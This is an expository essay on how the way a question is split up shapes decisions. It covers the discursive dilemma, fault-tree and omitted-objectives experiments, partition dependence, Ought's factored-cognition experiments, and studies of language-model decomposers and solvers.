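The philosopher Philip Pettit favours voting on premises. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes his view that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has publicly committed itself to reasons that require the decision and the members have had a chance to contest those reasons. Someone who loses a case can then see which finding to challenge. The group also has a record of what it accepted, which makes it easier to act consistently later.

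*Fulminante* shows why recorded reasons are useful. Because a jury gives only its overall verdict, White's group argued, drawing on a 1958 precedent, that nobody could know how much weight the jurors had given the coerced confession. The appeal court would have known more if the jurors had given a finding on each issue.

Kornhauser and Sager reply that reasons should not always take priority. They imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Two want the bistro, one for its food and the other because it is nearby, although she thinks the rib restaurant's food is better. The third wants the rib restaurant for its food. If the friends vote by issue, they choose quality over convenience by two to one, then judge the ribs better by two to one, and end up at a restaurant that only one of them wants. Since this is a matter of preference, they should go to the bistro. According to Rich and Knowlton,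 Kornhauser and Sager think reasons matter more when a group is trying to find out the truth, as scientists are, but they propose no general rule for courts.

Even when truth is the aim, neither method is always more accurate. Suppose that each of three judges has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each element of a contract claim, independently of the others. The chance that the court reaches the right verdict is then:

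| The truth | Voting on premises | Voting on liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both elements hold | 61% | 49% |
| Only one holds | 83% | 89% |
| Neither holds | 95% | 98% |

Voting on each element of liability is better at identifying defendants who are liable, while voting directly on liability is better at clearing those who are not. If all four combinations of true and false elements are equally common, both methods are right about 81 per cent of the time. The choice between them then depends on which mistake is worse, so the voting procedure contains a hidden value judgment, much as the division in Oregon's combining formula did.

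Rich and Knowlton think that courts can avoid much of the dilemma by keeping both results. In many countries, judges who disagree publish separate opinions, and their answers on particular issues can influence later cases even when no single set of reasons has a majority. In the Canadian case *R. v. Parranto*, nine judges produced four opinions, three of which supported the outcome. This is a good reason to preserve the details of a disagreement, but the court must still decide the case before it, as it had to decide whether Fulminante would get a new trial.

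The case for being responsive to members' overall judgments is strongest when every member rejects the conclusion that follows from the votes on premises. If a group gives up its pay rise against the wishes of every worker, it has probably left something out of its list of conditions or combined them badly. But voting on premises is easier to defend when the overall votes are close and the group has to justify its decision to outsiders.

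### Panels of advisers and tools

The same dilemma arises with a panel of advisers, human or artificial, who each answer the same set of connected yes-or-no questions. If a minister takes the majority answer to each question, the results may contradict one another. If the minister sees the answers before choosing whether to follow the majority on the premises or on the conclusion, the panel may give credible support to either course. *Fulminante* suggests that this choice can decide a case with the highest stakes. But the choice matters only when opinions are divided in a particular way, and Kornhauser and Sager accept that in most court cases it makes no difference.

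There is little reason to impose some of the theorem's conditions on tools. Judges have equal standing, so fairness requires anonymity among them, but nobody wrongs a forecasting program by trusting a more accurate one instead. Tools can also give probabilities, while List and Pettit's theorem covers only outright acceptance and rejection. If each tool's probabilities are consistent, averaging them gives consistent probabilities too.

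The result can still depend on which probabilities are averaged. Suppose one adviser gives a 90 per cent chance that there was an obligation and a 10 per cent chance that it was breached, another gives 10 and 90, and a third gives 90 and 90. All three treat the two questions as independent. The average for each premise is about 63 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a 40 per cent chance of liability. The advisers' own figures for liability are 9, 9 and 81 per cent, which average 33. Someone who would act at 35 per cent would therefore act on the first figure but not on the second.

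The theorem doesn't apply to a plan that gives each subquestion to a single solver. In the flood wall example, one engineer estimates the cost and another the damage avoided, so each is in effect a dictator on one question and no votes can conflict. But the verdict still depends on which questions the council assigned. Leaving out the village downstream changed the result, even though the engineers didn't disagree.

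This arrangement also makes the paradox harder to notice. It is visible in *Fulminante* only because the justices had views on the whole case as well as on its parts. Solvers who answer self-contained subquestions have no view of the conclusion, so they cannot all object to it as the three workers could. To restore that check, the council would have to ask someone who understands the whole problem what they think of the answer.

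## Experiments on what people leave out of a list

Someone who sees the whole problem can object to a bad conclusion but may still not notice a missing question. Psychologists have tested this by showing people lists with large gaps, and by asking people what they want from a decision and then showing them what they forgot.

### Why the car won't start

The best-known test used a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers use to divide a failure into its main causes and each of these into more specific ones. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that fails to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two versions that each left out three of the named branches.

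Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the instructions and results. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car didn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Students who noticed the gap should therefore have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". Their average answers, in per cent, were:

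| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

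Students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems" with the first pruned tree, and a little over a quarter with the second. They moved the rest to the branches they could see. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they got the same result. They also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving dangers off a list can therefore make the total danger look smaller.

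The researchers then showed the first pruned tree to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. These mechanics gave "all other problems" 21.5 per cent, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1 per cent. The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for students given the same tree, though Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because the experiment included only 29 of them. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust.

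Experts make similar omissions in real projects. Slovic and colleagues give an example that applies directly to the river town, where the council's list had no question about new houses behind the wall. Dams and levees make people feel safe, so they build more on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

The "correct" figures in the car experiment are other people's guesses, which nobody checked against records of real breakdowns. So the experiment shows that the list affects the estimates, but not which list produces the most accurate ones.

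Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three possible reasons for the effect. People may not think of causes the tree leaves out (availability), may count a missing cause under a branch that is still there (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). A reminder would help with the first problem, and clearer labels with the second, but neither would stop a council from trusting an impressive AI tool's list too much.

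### Splitting a category raises its share

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, explain this as *partition dependence*, meaning that the probabilities people assign depend on how the possibilities are divided. People seem to start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know.

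Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and an equal share. In a simple version,

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × own belief + *w* × (1 ÷ number of categories)

where *w* is the weight on the equal share. Suppose an engineer in the river town believes that there is a 60 per cent chance that the next flood will come from the river, a 25 per cent chance that it will come from the drains, and a 15 per cent chance that it will have some other cause. If *w* is 0.3, the engineer's answers depend on the form the council sends:

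| Cause | Own belief | Three categories | Drains split into "blocked" (15) and "too small" (10) | Drains not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60 | 52 | 49.5 | 57 |
| Drains | 25 | 27.5 | 18 + 14.5 = 32.5 | – |
| Anything else | 15 | 20.5 | 18 | 43 |

Splitting the drains into two categories raises their total from 27.5 to 32.5 per cent, although the engineer has learned nothing new. Removing the drains from the form lowers the combined share of drains and other causes from 48 to 43 per cent. Therefore, the same mechanism can produce both effects in the car experiment.

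Wording alone can suggest different categories. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses an example from experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. Asking how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. The questions mean the same thing, but answers lean towards a half for the first and a seventh for the second.

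A drift towards equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment, however. Each pruned tree merged four of the full tree's seven branches into one, leaving four. Students who knew nothing about cars and gave every branch an equal share would have assigned those causes 57 per cent in the full tree and 25 per cent in a pruned one, a fall of 32 points. The real falls were 33 and 38 points, even though the students clearly knew something about cars. So forgetting, or trust in the diagram, must also have played a part. Fox and Clemen argue, conversely, that earlier explanations such as availability and ambiguity cannot fully account for partition dependence.

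They also found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it. These experts design such questionnaires for a living, so knowing about the method does not seem to be enough to prevent the bias.

The same thing happens when people divide money. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that the grouping of beneficiaries affected how much people gave to each. The effect was weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. If a grants committee lists "sport", "music" and "theatre", the arts will probably get more than if it lists "sport" and "the arts". Whoever writes the form can shift money this way, deliberately or not.

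### Objectives people forget

In the fault-tree experiments, somebody else made the list, but people also leave things out of lists they make themselves, even lists of their own objectives. This is a framing problem because a person's objectives determine which outcomes count.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that were relevant to them, and matched the ticked items to their own lists. Ticked items without a match counted as forgotten. The averages were:

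| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives | Already on their own list | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school (weekend students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Students therefore forgot slightly more than half of their objectives. The first two groups had already chosen a school, so they had faced the question in real life. The third group was choosing internships at the time, had a week to think, and received a reminder halfway through.

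Many of the forgotten objectives were important. Among the full-time students, 71 per cent had left out at least one of their top five, and 10 per cent had left out the most important one. These students ranked their objectives straight after matching them, so they may have favoured their own ideas to look competent. The weekend students ranked theirs about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas were their own. In that group, 79 per cent had left out one of their top five, and 35 per cent had left out the top one.

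People might tick anything that sounds reasonable on a long list, so Bond and colleagues checked how carefully the internship students were rating objectives by adding one that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored 2.9 out of 9, compared with 6.8 for objectives the students had forgotten and 7.4 for those they had listed themselves. The students therefore seem to have taken the ratings seriously.

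The counts are less certain. The master list for internships included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", which are nearly the same. A student who had written only one of these might count the other as forgotten, although the rules allowed one entry to match several items. But some students matched very generously. One matched working with a multicultural group to meeting senior managers, which would make that student's list look more complete than it was.

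The experiments also didn't test whether remembering more objectives would have changed anyone's choice. Forgetting that location matters does no harm if all the internships are in the same city. A forgotten objective leads to a crux only if the options differ on it enough to change the decision.

### Which prompts help

*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports a follow-up in which students were asked why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 36 per cent said they hadn't thought hard enough and 49 per cent said they had focused on too few aspects. The earlier data also fit the second explanation. In one group, students had listed 2.6 objectives from the category they covered best and 0.6 from the category they covered worst, when an even spread would have produced 1.8 and 1.4.

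Showing people examples did not reduce the number of objectives they left out. In one experiment, 158 new business students listed their reasons for choosing a school. Some first saw four sample objectives: the school's reputation, its ranking, its faculty's reputation and the quality of its core marketing teaching. These students later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples may have kept students thinking about similar ideas, which seems likely since all four concern academic standing or quality. Giving students category headings from the start helped them write longer lists, but they still missed an average of 7.9 objectives.

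A second attempt worked better if people believed they had missed something. In the largest experiment, 295 students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

| Prompt | Average number added | Students who added any |
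|---|---|---|
| Review your list, without a warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.2 versus 7.3 out of 9), so the higher targets did not just produce padding. Most of the students who were asked for nine objectives fell well short, but that group added the most. Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to roughly double their first list.

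The warning contains no information about internships, so a very simple program could issue it. The person answering would supply the breadth. This weakens the premise that improving a list takes a tool with general understanding, at least when its users already have the relevant knowledge.

People still miss relevant objectives on a second attempt. In a smaller experiment, 20 doctoral students listed objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added more under headings such as personal objectives after graduating. This raised the average number of relevant objectives they listed from 9.6 to 12.5, out of 21.9. They recognised the rest only when they saw a master list, which the researchers had prepared by brainstorming and talking to other doctoral students. Preparing such a list would be much harder for a decision nobody has yet had to make.

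### When splitting improves an estimate

Splitting a question can still produce a better answer. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong studied quantities that people can estimate by multiplying several parts, such as a country's yearly petrol use, which is the number of cars times the distance each travels times the fuel each uses per kilometre. They first reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Splitting improved accuracy for the nine whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not for the other six.

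They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems and found the same pattern. For quantities that were not both extreme and uncertain, splitting the problem often made the estimates worse.

If people typically misjudge each of a question's three parts by a factor of 3, and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 6.7 (3 to the power √3). Splitting the question is then much better than guessing directly if the direct guess would be wrong by a factor of 20, but worse if it would be wrong by a factor of only 4.

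This supports giving parts of a large, unfamiliar question to bounded tools, which may estimate each part much better than people can. But the researchers supplied a good list of parts, which multiplied to the right quantity, so their experiments tested only solving the parts and combining the answers.

### Can solvers repair a poor list?

The people in the car experiment knew the whole question, had a category for anything missing, and had read that the list was probably incomplete, but they put back only between a sixth and two-fifths of what the researchers had removed. An engineer who is asked only "What will the wall cost?" has none of these advantages and no place to mention the village downstream.

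When a problem is divided among several solvers, the group can miss something even if each solver answers its own part correctly. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. Suppose that five engineers each study one system and correctly find that it has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on its own. Multiplying these chances gives an estimate of 1 in 10 billion for all five failing together. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables them all, the real danger is about a million times greater than that estimate.

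Solvers who partly notice a gap may still understate how much is missing. A decomposer who saw that students gave 14 per cent to "all other problems" would reasonably conclude that the named branches covered 86 per cent of breakdowns. Students who saw the full tree put that figure at 53 per cent.

Solvers mostly cannot repair a poor choice of subquestions on their own, so the decomposer has to choose the important ones or arrange for other people to correct the list. To get corrections, the decomposer can tell solvers the larger question, warn them that important items are probably missing, and ask for a specific number of additions. This should work best when at least one solver already knows about the missing item. If nobody in the town knows where the diverted water will go, asking for six more considerations may not bring up the village, and the council needs a hydrologist or a broader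 tool.

The students had plenty of general understanding and still forgot half of what they wanted, so general understanding doesn't guarantee a good list. A tool's list could therefore be useful even if it were incomplete, as long as it included something important that people had missed. But the experiment with sample objectives suggests that the council should write its own list before looking at the tool's, because the tool's suggestions may keep council members from thinking of things that only they know.

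## Ought's experiments with workers who see only part of a problem

The students in the car experiment knew the whole question and still overlooked most of what was missing. Starting in 2018, the non-profit research group Ought studied a harder arrangement, in which each person works on a small piece of a question and may not know what the whole question is. Ought (2018) aimed to answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking among agents "who don't know the big picture", and called this *factored cognition*. The hypothesis is that people can split almost any hard question into self-contained subquestions, and keep splitting those until each takes someone only a few minutes.

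Success in Ought's experiments would weaken the objection to tool AI but wouldn't refute it, because the participants had general understanding, which bounded tools lack, and were limited only in time and context.

### Building a strong system from limited steps

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, needed something like this hypothesis for a training method he called Iterated Amplification. The method is for tasks too hard for a person to do or even to judge, such as designing a transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process in which a person receives a question, chooses subquestions, gives each to a copy of a weak AI, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, so its copies are better assistants in the next round.

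After many rounds, the AI should approximate a huge team of people consulting one another. If everyone asks two subquestions, a team with ten levels below the top person has 2,047 members, and each further level roughly doubles that number. Nobody has to hire the team, because the AI imitates its results.

Christiano and his co-authors think splitting a task is "strictly easier" than solving it unaided, which is nearly the opposite of the strong version of the objection. Their experiments are consistent with this. One task was to find where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To find its position after 12 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 6, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 6 more. Across five tasks of this kind, the AI needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples when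 it learned the tasks from correct answers.

But a programmer had written the rules for splitting in advance, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. Ought's researchers expected that, for at least one task, finding the right subquestions would be much harder than just answering. That task is working out whether two sentences contradict each other without relying on anyone's feel for the language.

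Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed that a question-answering system built from small steps can in principle carry out any computation. He worked through two short expressions in a simple programming language by hand, and the system could then evaluate every other expression in that language by reusing his steps. So when factored cognition fails on a question that some program could answer, and time isn't the problem, it's probably because people working in small steps can't find the right steps to split the question into.

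The method also relies on the person's values. To compare two transit designs, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking how useful each is, what it costs, and what risks it carries. They acknowledge that combining the answers requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and they hope the AI will learn these from the person. Because there is no outside measure of a good transit system, the person's way of splitting the question and combining the answers defines a good answer. This is step 5 of the objection, but they treat it as a feature of the design. They also expect that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could take over choosing the subquestions, though such an AI would hardly be a bounded tool.

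### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought first tried a loose version of the idea. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a "relay" in which programmers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. A simple example is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

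The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four in 48 hours of work. Ought thought one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could solve 32 problems in 48 hours.

That comparison is unfair to the relay. Ought noted that some players could not have solved the problems under any conditions, so a failure might have nothing to do with dividing the work. The players were mostly strangers with little practice, spread thinly over many problems, and they needed several attempts to learn to prepare the next player's turn instead of rushing ahead. On one unsolved problem, the final answer was off by only 0.00000001. Goldhaber and his colleague Owain Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working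 alone at puzzles like these. They had made no rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with experience.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. In a problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle. A stranger could answer a self-contained subquestion like this one, but someone first had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed a fast test.

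The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code wrongly ruled out a digit, and the error was still there when the chain reached its last player. Goldhaber and Evans think it probably contributed to the failure. The chain lacked a useful subquestion as well as time. "Where is the bug?" is a poor question to give a stranger, because answering it often requires understanding both the puzzle and the program. An earlier player could have asked instead whether the code gives the right answer for a small case that is easy to work out by hand. Ought lists tests of this sort among the strategies that seemed to help.

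The relay was also a weak test of the hypothesis in one respect, because every player could read the original puzzle.

### Reading a passage in ninety-second pieces

In a second set of trials, Ought's Mosaic software enforced the isolation. It arranged a question and its subquestions as a tree and showed each participant one piece at a time. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. The groups needed at least one to two hours for a question that one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes, so they finished only a few.

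Ought tentatively judged from this evidence that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." Its researchers were confident that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the trials had probably not yet reached the hard part. The rules caused some of the delay, because a 90-second limit made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a person could read and write.

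To save time, Ought then brought in "oracles", participants who knew the full background and answered the less informative subquestions directly. This made sense for an experiment about splitting problems, but it meant that someone who could see the whole problem was deciding which subquestions were informative.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought moved from dividing up the work itself to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's work (*What we do and why*, 2019). The expert sees everything and lays out the argument, and people with limited context only check it. Their task is closer to what people using AI tools might have to do if a more capable system chose the questions for them.

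In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true.

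The rule for combining ratings treated an argument as only as strong as its weakest step, so a claim counted as false if the judges' combined rating for any step fell below a threshold. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 were false. The longer versions of the arguments averaged about four steps.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the reviews' contents weren't obvious from the claims. Checking the arguments step by step worked somewhat better. The judges gave at least one step a low rating (below 25 per cent, using a cautious average) in 9 of the 25 arguments for false claims, but in only one of the arguments for true claims. So people who never see the whole argument can sometimes find the faulty step.

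How well the method did overall depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' ratings:

| Which rating counts for each step | Rating needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| A quarter of the way up | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The middle one | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The settings in the first row look good partly because Ought chose them after seeing the data. The choice of settings matters so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though no argument had more than a handful of steps. Most judges also tended to believe the claims they read, including false ones.

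Longer arguments would make this worse. In the first row, the judges accepted 42 per cent of the true claims. If the steps were independent, each sound step would have passed about 81 per cent of the time (0.81 to the power 4.2 is about 0.42), and an argument with 20 sound steps would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. Ought hoped that deeper arguments would eventually work better because each step could be simpler, but its data showed no clear difference between the shorter and longer versions.

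The mistakes resemble those in the experiments on incomplete lists. With the settings in the second row, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had missed that key evidence was absent. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but nothing links the reviewer's excitement to the politics. The reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing link because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation shows that something is missing.

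Sometimes the missing information was scattered too widely to fit into one step. In one film review, quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" suggested that the film's activists were in high school. Remarks throughout the review showed that they were older, but no short passage was enough to correct the impression. Fodor's point that anything may turn out to be relevant applies even within a one-page film review.

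Better rules might have prevented some of these errors. Ought proposed simplifying the steps and letting the second expert make counterclaims, but had not yet tried either. Ought's appendix also gives reasons not to generalise in either direction. The same staff wrote the claims and the arguments, they chose claims that suited short arguments, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument.

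Ought later gave the idea a more modest purpose. Its introduction for programmers, *Factored Cognition*, presents it as a way to make a language model's reasoning explicit so that people can supervise it. Even a slow or clumsy division of labour can be useful for that, if the supervisors notice what the steps leave out.

### Can people factor problems in general?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that the relay had failed for reasons anyone with experience of a sizeable company could have predicted. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems very well. But Christiano's approach requires people to split nearly every problem and subproblem they meet on the way to safe AI, so it may fail if there is even one they can't split without missing something crucial. If people could split 99 per cent of subproblems and the approach needed 300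 splits, the chance of all 300 succeeding would be about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power 300).

This is a strong argument against relying on splitting alone. It applies less to a town council using AI tools, because the council can give a hard piece to one person with a month to think about it. Some of Wentworth's evidence is also thin. A relay player told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. But Goldhaber and Evans describe at least one solved problem in which the players quickly built on each other's work.

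Wentworth's more interesting example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. Between them they know the business and the law, but he expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to get a much better one. An owner without that expertise doesn't know which facts matter legally, and the lawyer doesn't know what to ask. An engineer in the same discussion described a similar difficulty in designing devices. The best way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change the software, or to find out that the customer's requirements weren't quite what the team had thought. Someone who asks only how to improve the laser won't discover either.

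The writer Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying too much on human institutions. Employees have different interests, even when most mean well, and they are expensive, so organisations must use them sparingly. Copies of one AI could share a goal and cost very little. Wei Dai argued that economists' standard explanations of why firms are inefficient depend on people wanting different things, and that most of the inefficiency would disappear from their models if everyone wanted the same thing. Christiano and colleagues had made related points in 2018, adding that the copies can work one after another and that the team only has to do slightly better than a single copy for the training to be useful. Wei Dai was still sceptical of the overall scheme and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

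Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had trouble coordinating. Much of the trouble was finding out what other people knew. Another participant gave the example of a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked and pay the house for the risk. Their goals had hardly differed, but none of them could easily see how much a precaution burdened somebody else. Wei Dai replied that work of this kind may not matter much if labour is practically free.

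Most of this exchange is about coordination: how workers pass on what they know, whom they trust, and whether their incentives distort what they report. Wei Dai's reply is persuasive on this, at least about incentives. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, added that the designers of an AI team could work out a careful procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a human organisation has to train each new employee. Wentworth agreed, but thought researchers should test such procedures on people first. A good procedure might fix the problems the relay had with messy notes and inexperienced players.

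The contract and the laser are examples of a different problem, choosing the subquestions. Sharing a goal is not enough for the owner to know what to mention or for the lawyer to know what to ask. Identical workers may even be worse at choosing subquestions than a mixed group, because they miss the same things.

Cheap labour could help with both problems, because a team with thousands of spare workers could ask some of them how to approach the question, try many different splits, and have others look for gaps. But someone must then decide which splits to trust. In the relay, a correct answer was easy to recognise because the Project Euler website checks it automatically. A council considering a flood wall has no such check, and Ought's judges often failed to notice a gap in an argument of only a few steps.

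## Language-model systems in which one model splits the task and others solve the parts

Ought's volunteers took turns splitting questions, solving the parts and combining the answers, so when an attempt failed it was hard to tell which step had gone wrong. With language models, researchers can change one role at a time. They can use a weaker model to split the task while keeping the same solver, then do the reverse, and compare how much performance drops. If choosing the subquestions is the hard part, performance should drop more when the weaker model splits the task than when it solves the parts.

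### Copying a larger model's subquestions

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Divide-or-Conquer?* with models that are now outdated. The stronger was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the weaker was Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. One model received a question and wrote up to three subquestions. Another, the solver, answered them and combined its answers to answer the original question.

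They then tried to make Vicuna better at each job by training it on GPT-3.5's work. For splitting, it learned to reproduce GPT-3.5's subquestions, and for solving, it learned to reproduce GPT-3.5's answers. The tests were GSM8K (school maths problems), DROP (questions about a passage of text) and Bamboogle (questions that each require two facts). The scores, out of 100, were:

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
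|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

A weak solver hurt performance far more than a weak decomposer on all three tests. After training, the small decomposer matched or nearly matched GPT-3.5, while the small solver stayed well behind.

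The maths column is weaker evidence about copying than it looks, because Vicuna lost only 2 points as a decomposer before training. DROP is more informative, because the untrained decomposer lost almost 9 points there and training recovered nearly all of them. One DROP question was how many field goals two football teams kicked in the first half. The untrained model generated subquestions about which teams were playing, what they scored and who led at the end. After training, it generated subquestions about how many field goals each team kicked in the first half.

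Wu and colleagues explain the result by what each job requires. Splitting "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" only requires recognizing that two ages are needed, while answering it requires knowledge of the ages themselves. They suggest that the skill of splitting is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire", where distilling means training a small model on a larger one's output. On this hypothesis, a large model learns the skill from an enormous amount of text, but a small model can then learn it from relatively few of the large model's examples. They compare this to physics, where discovering a law from observations is much harder than learning it in class.

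Skill at splitting problems also carried over to new material. A decomposer trained only on school maths scored 51.1 on DROP, and one trained only on DROP scored 63.2 on school maths, both within 5 points of GPT-3.5. Solvers trained and tested in the same two ways scored 8.0 and 11.3.

Learning to split maths problems made Vicuna much worse at solving them. When it had to do both, its score fell from 28.4 to 6.0. It had become close to a bounded tool that could write useful subquestions about problems it could hardly ever solve. This counts against the premise that choosing subquestions takes general understanding, at least for short problems like these.

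But this training still relied on general understanding acquired earlier. Vicuna had already learned from a wide range of text, and GPT-3.5 wrote all the training examples. The arrangement has the same weakness as a standing checklist, since nothing in the training would lead the small model to produce a question that GPT-3.5 never produces.

### Tasks where the plan has to change

A school maths problem includes all the relevant facts. More recent experiments use longer tasks, such as finding a suitable product on a shopping site, where each step depends on the result of the last. Here, the model that splits the task matters much more.

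Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, divided such tasks among three models. A planner set the next subgoal, an actor carried it out by clicking and typing, and a memory manager retrieved notes from earlier successes. The researchers enlarged one model at a time while keeping the other two small, and fitted the results to

success rate = α × log(model size) + β

The slope α was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. So doubling the size of the actor gives about three quarters of the gain from doubling the size of the planner, and doubling the memory manager gives about a third. The planner's lead over the actor is modest, and each line was fitted to only a few model sizes.

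The difference was clearer when Wu and colleagues trained one role and left the others alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high score. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Website | Only the planner trained | Only the actor trained |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3 | 48.8 |
| Google Maps | 58.5 | 58.5 |
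| Coursera | 38.1 | 31.0 |
| Allrecipes | 28.9 | 22.2 |

Their explanation is that the actor works under the planner's instructions, so it can do little about a bad plan.

However, besides splitting the task, this planner sees the screen at every step, revises the plan when something unexpected happens, and can end the task too early. A larger planner may therefore help by reading web pages better, even if it doesn't choose better subgoals.

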